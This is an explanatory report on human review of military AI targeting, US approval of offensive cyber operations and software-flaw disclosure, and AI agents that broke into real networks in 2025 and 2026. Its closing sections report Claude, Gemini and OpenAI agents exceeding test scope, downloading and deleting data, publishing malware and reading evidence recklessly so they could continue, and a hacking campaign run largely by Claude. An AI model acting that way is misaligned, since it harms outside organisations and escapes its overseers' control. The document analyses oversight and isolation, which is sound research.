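*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, is the study of Israeli personnel. The team built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 people in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no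 evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers always defer to a computer. It is weaker evidence about whether they would catch its mistakes, because willingness to approve recommendations does not show how accurately someone judges them. A person who distrusts every recommendation equally may still be unable to tell a school from a barracks.

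In an Australian Army paper, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested software that labels people and objects on a screen. Participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without the labels. In simple scenes, where people trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference. Holbrook's participants, who were trying to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, mostly deferred to the machine. Those who kept their answer had started out more confident (66 out of 100) than those who reversed it (49). People seem to defer most when they cannot see for themselves, as is often the case for an officer looking at a label on a blurred image.

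Advice can also change moral judgments. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command exercise. The cadets then decided how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an invented war. After the adviser recommended keeping total deaths as low as possible, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Because every cadet received advice, the study cannot show how many would have changed their answer just because they were asked again. It still suggests that a proportionality judgment may depend on which recommendation an officer saw last.

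Wrong machine advice can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong answers also biased physicians' diagnoses.

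### What these experiments leave out

The machines in these experiments are wrong far more often than an army would tolerate. Holbrook's robot disagreed half the time regardless of the correct answer, whereas useful targeting software might be right nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. The experiments may therefore understate how readily reviewers accept a good system's rare mistakes.

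The experiments also end quickly. A participant makes ten or twelve decisions, while an officer may be on the four-hundredth name of a night shift with a commander waiting for the list. Participants' mistakes don't kill anyone, and they face no complaints for being slow. These differences could explain why Israeli personnel were wary of software in an experiment while an Israeli officer reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. A person may prefer human intelligence and still approve what the software proposes, because checking it would mean falling behind.

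Most of the tests also begin with a recommendation on the screen. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related "triage trap", in which software narrows the choices before a commander knows there was a choice to make. For example, an officer who is shown only the forty best-ranked buildings cannot ask about the others, however careful the review.

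### How many errors get past ten reviewers

None of these studies measured how many wrong targets a military headquarters catches as its target list grows. Invented numbers can illustrate why the length of the list matters.

Suppose a headquarters keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock, which takes about thirty people in eight-hour shifts and provides 14,400 minutes of review time a day. Suppose also that 10 percent of the nominations are wrong, and that the reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors when the daily list has 1,000 nominations but only 40 percent when it has 5,000, roughly the highest daily capacity reported for Maven.

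| Nominations a day | Minutes for each | Wrong | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 500 | 200 | 300 |

Making the list five times longer increases the number of missed errors 15-fold, assuming the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80 to 40 percent. Even if they still caught 80 percent with less than three minutes per item, 100 errors would get through.

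*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in high-risk fields, expresses the same reasoning as a formula. If *V* is the number of items, *p* the share that are wrong and *d* the chance that a reviewer catches an error, the number of errors missed is *Vp*(1 − *d*). An institution sees only the errors it catches (*Vpd*). In the example, the number caught rises from 80 to 200, so a commander who counted rejected targets would conclude that the reviewers had improved.

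Adding a second reviewer can reduce the number of missed errors. If two people each miss 20 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 20 percent of 20 percent, or four of the 100 wrong targets. But if the same ten people do both reviews, each has 7.2 minutes per target instead of 14.4 and will probably miss more.

The mistakes may also be related. Suppose that ten of the 100 wrong targets come from false entries in a database that both reviewers trust, so neither can catch them. Each reviewer also misses ten of the other 90, and by chance they both miss about one of the same targets. About 11 errors then get through instead of four, and a third or fourth reviewer who trusted the same database could not bring the number below ten. When an error rests entirely on the shared record, as at Minab, a second reviewer provides reassurance but does not make the error more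 likely to be caught.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93 because they noticed different things. None of them caught the other seven, which were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The Minab target file also had an omission, because an analyst's note never reached it.

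### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Slower tempo.** Giving each of 5,000 nominations the full 14.4 minutes would take 50 reviewers on duty at all times, or about 150 people in total. The alternative is to stop at 1,000 nominations. No published experiment appears to have measured how military reviewers' accuracy changes with the time they have per target. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, switching was only about three percentage points higher in the harder rounds, but those rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible. The case for slowing down therefore depends mostly on arithmetic and the common-sense point that an officer can't open a second source in 20 seconds.

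Extra minutes help only if the reviewer has independent data to check the advice against. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written drafts with planted errors, and limited how many lines of the original company accounts it could look up. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. There were only 25 faulty drafts at each level, and an AI doesn't get tired as an officer does. But neither an AI nor an officer can detect a plausible false entry just by rereading it. If the advice concerns a building, the reviewer could check it against a new satellite image or a public map that wasn't used to produce the original recommendation.

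This is the most promising remedy, and it does not always slow the review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who check court files in cases where the defendant has not responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents were more accurate than those without it and took 24 to 34 percent less time. However, a target file may lack the documents a reviewer needs, which a court file usually contains.

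The evidence is mixed on whether people review recommendations better when the software explains them. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or confidence scores. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a medical review, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. In the Israeli experiments, more detail removed the preference for human intelligence, and the researchers thought it led to more thoughtful evaluation. This helps if the software is right, but if it is wrong, the added detail could persuade an officer to approve a strike that distrust would have stopped. A link to the original photograph is safer than a paragraph of reasons, because the officer can check the software's claim against the photograph.

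**Planted errors.** A headquarters could insert target nominations it knows are wrong and count how many its reviewers reject. If they reject 40 of 50, their estimated detection rate is 80 percent, give or take about 11 points. This test would reveal a fall from 80 to 40 percent, which the count of rejected targets in the example concealed. There is little evidence that planting errors makes military reviewers more alert, so for now it is better treated as a way to measure their performance. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, which even Litvak cannot guarantee for psychology papers. Someone would also have to ensure that no planted target could reach a weapon.

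**Training.** The West Point results are encouraging but do not prove that training made the difference. Compared with the public, the cadets did much better during practice (77 percent correct against 52), knew more about AI and took the test three years later. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more senior radiology trainees were much less prone to automation bias, though it tested only 20 of them. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that very short courses could backfire, since people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with none. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn from feedback. Target reviewers may get very little feedback, because many never find out who was in the building that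 was struck.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer, which reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in their own research had to decide first, and most still reversed their decision when the robot gave a different answer. Deciding first helps little if the person has no good evidence to base the decision on.

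### A moratorium, or less reliance on the last approval

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. The moratorium would last until governments ensured, among other things, that the data were reliable and that users could explain and trace the system's output and mentally handle its speed and scale.

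The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. But an army that chooses a faster method of targeting creates its own time pressure, and Human Rights Watch's best argument is that the army cannot then use that pressure as an excuse for failing to check its targets.

Results from the military experiments on automation bias vary, so the briefing overstates the problem by presenting it as something that happens whenever people use these systems. A moratorium would also have drawbacks, since people helped by AI usually do better than people alone.

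Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that last-moment human approval is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because those decisions are also the most rushed. His example is a white van that may carry explosives or a family. Soldiers judge such a van by its route, timing and behaviour. If those clues are consistent enough to guide a soldier, he says, engineers can put them into a model, and if they are not, a frightened soldier's intuition is no safer.

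Somebody must also decide how many real threats an army is willing to miss in order to avoid killing civilians. Santoro wants commanders and designers to set that balance beforehand instead of leaving it to each operator. People would still supervise the whole system and intervene if it showed signs of going wrong, but they would not review each shot.

The results of Vaccaro and colleagues support Santoro's argument where software does the task better than the reviewer and count against it where software does worse. An army would have to show which is the case, and no current accuracy figures for Maven are public. Santoro also assumes that the operator has no more information than the system. A reviewer with a fresh image or a phone line to someone near the building is in a stronger position. A balance set in advance can also be a bad one. Israeli officers described limits on civilian deaths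 that were set in advance, and applying them consistently would only have spread the harm.

The two arguments apply to different kinds of targets. A Patriot crew can't choose when a missile arrives, so most of its safety has to come from design, training and the choice of firing mode. For fixed targets, Human Rights Watch is right that the attacker usually creates the shortage of time, since a headquarters planning to hit a thousand buildings could choose to hit five hundred. But limiting the number of target nominations and requiring independent evidence would address that more directly than banning the software.

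Shereshevsky is more worried about lawful strikes than about mistakes. The law of war permits armies to attack military targets but does not require them to attack every one, and in the past armies lacked the staff to find most of them. Software that proposes fifty targets a day removes that limit. If he is right, even a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve far more strikes than an army could once have planned. He and the law professor Yuval Shany have considered stricter rules for strikes planned with AI, such as presuming a strike illegal if the expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number, or allowing civilian harm only for high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that his concern comes from theory, and that a government set on destruction might do as much damage without AI.

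## Approval of offensive cyber operations

Offensive cyber operations alter, disrupt or destroy something on a foreign computer network. The United States approves them through a separate process because Directive 3000.09 excludes cyberspace capabilities. Presidents have disagreed about how many departments should have a say before the armed forces carry out such an operation.

### The 2012 directive

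President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in October 2012. It was top secret, but Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked it the following year. The directive separates cyber collection, which means secretly breaking into computer systems to gather intelligence, from operations meant to affect someone else's network.

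Only the president could approve an operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property or foreign relations, or significant retaliation against the United States. But the head of the agency that would conduct the operation decided whether the operation met that description.

Agencies also had to coordinate their plans with the State Department and with one another. Policy discussions had to consider the risk of retaliation, the intelligence the government might lose, the stability of the internet and the precedent for other countries. Disputes went up to committees of deputy secretaries and then of secretaries. The government needed consent from any country where it expected effects or where American computers used in the operation were located. The exceptions were self-defence, military action that the president had approved, and other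 cases that the president judged necessary.

Suppose the armed forces want to disable a server in a neutral country that hackers are using to attack American banks. Diplomats want to ask the neutral government first. The CIA objects because it has been reading the hackers' messages on that server for a year. The Treasury asks what will happen to a payments company that rents space on the same machine. These concerns are all reasonable, but the hackers may move to another server before officials resolve them.

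In emergencies, PPD-20 allowed the defence secretary to act without the president's prior approval to prevent imminent deaths or major damage, as long as the action was limited, non-lethal and unlikely to have significant consequences. The secretary then had to report it to the president as soon as feasible.

The directive set looser rules for espionage. It kept the existing procedures for cyber collection, and its definition of collection included gathering information for future operations. The hypothetical break-in at a power company, which country B mistook for preparation for an attack, would have counted as collection. It would have needed the president's approval only if the agency head had foreseen a reaction like B's.

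### Delegation to the Pentagon

President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. John Bolton, then national security adviser, wrote that cyber operations had been "frozen solid" when he arrived.

*DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference* (Ney, 2020) is the best-known official description of the memorandum, which lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. Ney said the department had to develop, review and approve these operations at "warp-speed". Lin (2022) writes in *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* that whoever receives the authority can make coordination and approval decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make. Some decisions stay with the president, but the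 public does not know which.

The Pentagon used these powers in 2018 to cut off internet access at a Russian "troll farm" that had spread disinformation around the 2016 US election. A White House official later said the new process was much quicker and had brought "operational success", according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. There are no published figures on how many operations the old process delayed or rightly stopped.

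Diplomats lost much of their influence. Lin cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon could override a State Department objection without explaining why and without the White House knowing. Congress had little chance to object either, because it waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum. After reading it, Representative Jim Langevin, who had pressed for it, said he was more confident that "the necessary checks are in place", according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*.

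The Biden administration restored some of the review. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reported in November 2022 that a revised memorandum, then awaiting the president's review, kept most of the Pentagon's powers. The memorandum required the Pentagon to send the White House details of its plans well in advance and gave other agencies a documented way to dispute an operation. The State Department had wanted more review. Its critics answered that the department had slowed joint operations for years, while Cyber Command, the military headquarters for these operations, had acted quickly to help Ukraine.

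Lin thinks the level of approval should depend on a cyber operation's possible effects, which range from barely noticeable to strategic. He would require the president's approval for anything that could affect an adversary's nuclear command systems and leave most other operations to the Pentagon. He also wants the government to publish examples of each kind. His approach seems the best answer to the dispute, although it depends on predicting the effects correctly.

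The argument for fast approval is also weaker for planned operations than for those that depend on a brief opportunity. PPD-20 noted that gaining access to a specific target and building the tools can take considerable time. Diplomats could use that time to review the plan if the Pentagon told them about it early enough.

### Private companies join in

The main public change in 2026 was a memorandum that Trump signed on 12 August. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026) lets vetted American companies break into and disrupt the networks of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and give written approval before a company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that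 would amount to a use of force under international law.

A company that finds it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by entering a computer in the United States, must stop and report it immediately. It may also have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract.

Requiring someone to sign for each operation is in some ways stricter than delegating to commanders. In *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), the law firm Wiley nevertheless sees similarities to the NSPM-13 process. The new memorandum does not specify how much one approval may cover. An operation might involve one server or, if a company uses an AI agent, thousands of separate actions that no director has seen.

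The memorandum also tells officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly directed by one, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. That assumption is risky because some criminal hackers also work for intelligence services. A gang's home government could see an approved operation against the gang as an American attack on the state. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution.

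### The board that decides whether to keep a flaw

Many cyber operations depend on a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Everyone who uses the software, including Americans, stays exposed until the maker learns of the flaw and releases a fix. But if the government tells the maker, American spies lose a way into foreign networks.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a software vulnerability or keep it secret for its own use. The White House published the VEP's charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) noted that this followed the loss of classified hacking tools, which others then used in large attacks.

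Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA), a Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and finds many of the flaws, runs the board's secretariat.

The board considers how widely people use the software and how much harm an attacker could do with the flaw. It also weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, the interests of American companies, and relations with other countries. Members try to agree and otherwise vote by majority. A member that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

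Some flaws never reach the board, sometimes because the government has promised a foreign partner or a seller not to reveal them. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone but did not submit the method for review, saying it had not bought the technical details.

The government has published few results. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* reports that the numbers of flaws submitted and excluded remain classified.

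The 39 disclosures therefore show little about how the board usually decides. If the 29 new disclosures were 90 percent of the new flaws it reviewed, it kept about three secret, but if they were a third, it kept 58 secret. The ten older cases suggest that the yearly reconsideration has some effect. But the government does not know how many of the 39 flaws were fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

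AI may soon give the board far more work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is already measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Anthropic reported early in 2026 that Claude had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. If American agencies submitted that many in a year, a board that met monthly would have to decide on about 42 at each meeting. Daniel (2026), who oversaw the process as Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* that it has to change.

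More discoveries also weaken the case for keeping flaws secret. If an American AI model can find a flaw in an afternoon, a Chinese or Russian one may find it the same week. By keeping the flaw secret, the government would leave its own citizens exposed in exchange for a shorter and less certain advantage.

### NotPetya

The most expensive known leak of a secret software flaw began at the NSA. The agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for more than five years, according to the Washington Post. Someone then stole the NSA's tool for exploiting it. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April.

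On 27 June Russian military intelligence released destructive software, now known as NotPetya, through an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used. It spread by itself, partly through a flaw the NSA had exploited, and made computers unusable. It soon spread beyond Ukraine through the networks of international companies. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild its systems, the drug maker Merck lost production, and a hospital group in Pennsylvania lost access to patient records. It also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

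| Decision | Who made it | What a reviewer could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Windows flaw secret | US government | How many computers had it, and that a thief might take the tool |
| Tell Microsoft | NSA | That the tool was no longer secret |
| Release NotPetya in Ukraine | Russian military | That it would spread, but not everywhere it would go |
| Attack the Pennsylvania hospitals | Apparently nobody | Nothing, because the software spread there without a new order |

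The VEP covers only the choice to keep or disclose the flaw, and it is not public whether the board ever reviewed this one. Members could have seen that a flaw in a vast number of computers would be dangerous in anyone else's hands, even though they could not have foreseen NotPetya, which another government built and released. According to the Post, some officials had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep.

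Earlier disclosure would have helped by giving owners five years, rather than 15 weeks, to install Microsoft's fix before NotPetya appeared. It might not have prevented the attack, because many organisations had not installed the fix and NotPetya had other ways to reach some computers that had it.

When the charter was published, Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in a statement carried by SiliconANGLE (2017) that the government must guard the flaws it keeps as carefully as the armed forces guard traditional weapons. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a thief can copy a hacking tool and share it worldwide. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as they would with a missing missile.

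A Russian officer presumably approved NotPetya's release, but after that no one could approve or refuse each new victim. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that NotPetya brought down one large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. In a hypothetical case where the number of infected computers doubles every five minutes, one becomes 4,096 within an hour. A committee that met after that hour would be too late to approve or refuse the spread, and if the software accepted no commands, the committee could not order it to stop either. In that case, the August memorandum's duty to stop an operation that exceeds its limits would also be useless.

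Humans therefore have to exercise control over such software before its release. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, also spread well beyond its target. But its makers had designed it to sabotage only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and it did little harm elsewhere. An approver can demand limits like these and have testers try to break them. If nobody can show that the software will stay within them, the only reliable decision is not to release it.

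### Reviewing an intrusion and reviewing a strike

Ney said Pentagon lawyers review cyber operations much as they review other operations. They ask what the objective is, where the target is and what it does, how the unit will get in, and which civilians or public services might be affected. An officer approving a strike on the hypothetical warehouse would be familiar with most of these questions.

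The answers are less reliable for a network. Specialists know roughly how far a bomb's blast will reach, and they can count the houses within that distance. The effects of disabling a server depend on which other systems rely on it, such as a clinic's appointment system. Satellite images can't show these dependencies, the server's owner may not know all of them, and they may change within a week.

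Some effects also depend on how people respond. Ney described an operation in Iraq in 2017 that disrupted communications at an enemy command post. The enemy moved to backup sites that US forces had not known about, which exposed those sites to air strikes. The disruption was valuable because of this move, which an approver would have had to predict. Ney also warned that the targeted government may see an operation as a use of force even if American lawyers do not.

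Mistakes in cyber operations are harder to find afterwards than mistakes in physical strikes. Journalists could film the ruins of the school in Minab, but a patient who waits six hours because a hospital's computers have failed may never learn that a foreign military caused the failure, and the attackers may not learn it either. Auditors would need complete records of what the attacking unit did, because there may be no other evidence linking it to the harm.

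Cyber operations have an advantage over bombs because attackers can often make the damage temporary. Refusing to approve one is therefore not always the cautious choice, since a commander who intends to disable a radar and cannot do it through its computers may use a missile instead.

### Automatic defence and its limits

Defenders often have less time than any approval process needs. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first observed use in an attack. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one minute by 2028. A defender who waits over a weekend for permission to install a fix is therefore taking a much bigger risk than five years ago, although these figures do not mean that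 every network is attacked that quickly.

The article also argues that the approver may add little. It cites Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who entered changes to Pentagon cloud systems on behalf of engineers in China. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the escorts often lacked the skill to understand what they were entering. An approver who doesn't understand the changes slows the defence down without making it safer.

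The case for automatic action is strong inside one's own network. Suppose software at an air base detects a laptop spreading malware to other machines and disconnects it within a second. An officer would lose ten minutes of work if the alarm were false, but the base might lose every computer if the software had to wait for approval during a real attack. The owner has consented, the effects mostly stay on the owner's machines, and someone can reconnect the laptop. PPD-20 similarly exempted network defence from its review only if it involved no unauthorised access to anyone's computers.

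Even so, automatic action inside a network can do serious damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Network owners should decide beforehand which systems the software may never shut down without human approval, such as a hospital's monitors or a base's air-defence radar, and should test updates on a few machines first.

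Speed is a much weaker argument for skipping human approval when software acts outside the defended network. The attack on the air base may appear to come from a hijacked server in a neutral country, and that server may belong to a clinic. Automatically disabling it would harm the clinic, and the hackers could switch to another server a minute later. A human approver can find out who owns the server, ask the intelligence agencies whether they are watching it, and call the neutral government. The base's own software can keep blocking the attack while the approver makes these checks.

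## AI agents inside real networks, 2025 and 2026

AI agents broke into real networks in 2025 and 2026, sometimes at people's direction and sometimes by accident. In 2025 a Chinese state-linked group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, and people approved the main steps. In 2026 agents from several American companies entered outside systems that nobody had meant them to attack, mostly during security tests. Nobody approved or refused those intrusions, because the developers learned of them only weeks or months later.

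### Where people made the decisions in 2025

Anthropic noticed the Chinese campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in a full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but the report does not set out the evidence. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

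People chose the targets, and Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work. In a shorter account, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The operators decided when to move from studying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take and keep.

These reviews were short. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours in a database, and a person took 5 to 20 minutes to approve what to copy. Even if every target had needed six 20-minute decisions, one person could have made them all for 30 targets in 60 hours. The human workload was probably larger, because Anthropic puts the human share of the effort at 10 to 20 percent, while the two examples imply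 3 to 5 percent. People may have spent some of the extra time checking Claude's work, since it sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as secret.

A person had to agree each time the operation became more intrusive, which is roughly what a careful military lawyer would ask for. This gave the victims no protection, because the approver wanted the operation to succeed. The operators may have refused some steps, for example if the data was not worth the risk of discovery, but they would have done so for the group's benefit. A rule that only required human approval at each escalation would have permitted the whole campaign.

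The supplier's monitoring was the check that worked. Claude ran on Anthropic's servers, and the sustained activity eventually triggered the company's detection systems. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and alerted the authorities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

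Attackers can avoid depending on a supplier like this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined hacking software built for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, no company sees the requests. The centre found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. Established defences still work, though organisations that neglect basic security have less room for error than before.

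### Security tests that reached real companies

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. A common test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models doing these exercises broke into real systems.

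Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but not which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also left off the cyber safeguards that its released models carry, to measure what the models could do. The test therefore relied mainly on the lack of an internet connection to keep Claude away from outside systems. However, a misconfiguration had left the test environments, built by an outside company called Irregular, connected to the internet.

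In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems but stopped when it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has examined that incident less closely than the others, but it suggests an easy precaution, which is to give every agent a working way to stop and call a person.

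*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports three similar accidents with Google's Gemini, also in tests run by Irregular. Again, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the internet was available by mistake. Gemini stopped each time after it identified the systems it had entered as a real company's. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, though much less is public about that case.

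| Agent | Intrusion | Developer learned of it | Victims informed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By September | September |
| Three other Claude models | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Gemini | May | Late July | Date not given | 18 September |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |

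None of these developers noticed an intrusion while it was happening. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed either, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The registry's automatic defences removed the malicious software within about an hour, but apparently nobody traced it back to a test.

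Anthropic had complete transcripts of these runs all along, but nobody had read them closely enough. Its first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts that staff found only in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

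### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that account, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The later analysis found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Researchers took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from computers during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79 percent of the responses as coming from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly done the same about 1 percent of the time.

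In another experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 shortly before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent of the time when it came three steps earlier. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, and the runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An officer who approves an agent's mission in the morning therefore can't assume that the agent will still follow the limits in its instructions in the afternoon. Something outside the model has to enforce those limits, such as an isolated network.

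In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had hidden their actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. METR's separate investigation matters because Anthropic was assessing its own product. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

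Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents but not every accident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent that broke into an Australian government website to research public spending on medicines. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the task as a test run. It was not a hacking exercise, and the agent was working on real websites rather than in a simulation. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

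Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a breach by an OpenAI agent from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

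Almost eight weeks after the breach, OpenAI's security team documented it during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, in an email about a "security vulnerability" sent at 2.42 in the morning to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, then spent several days confirming the problem. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived and 92 days after the breach.

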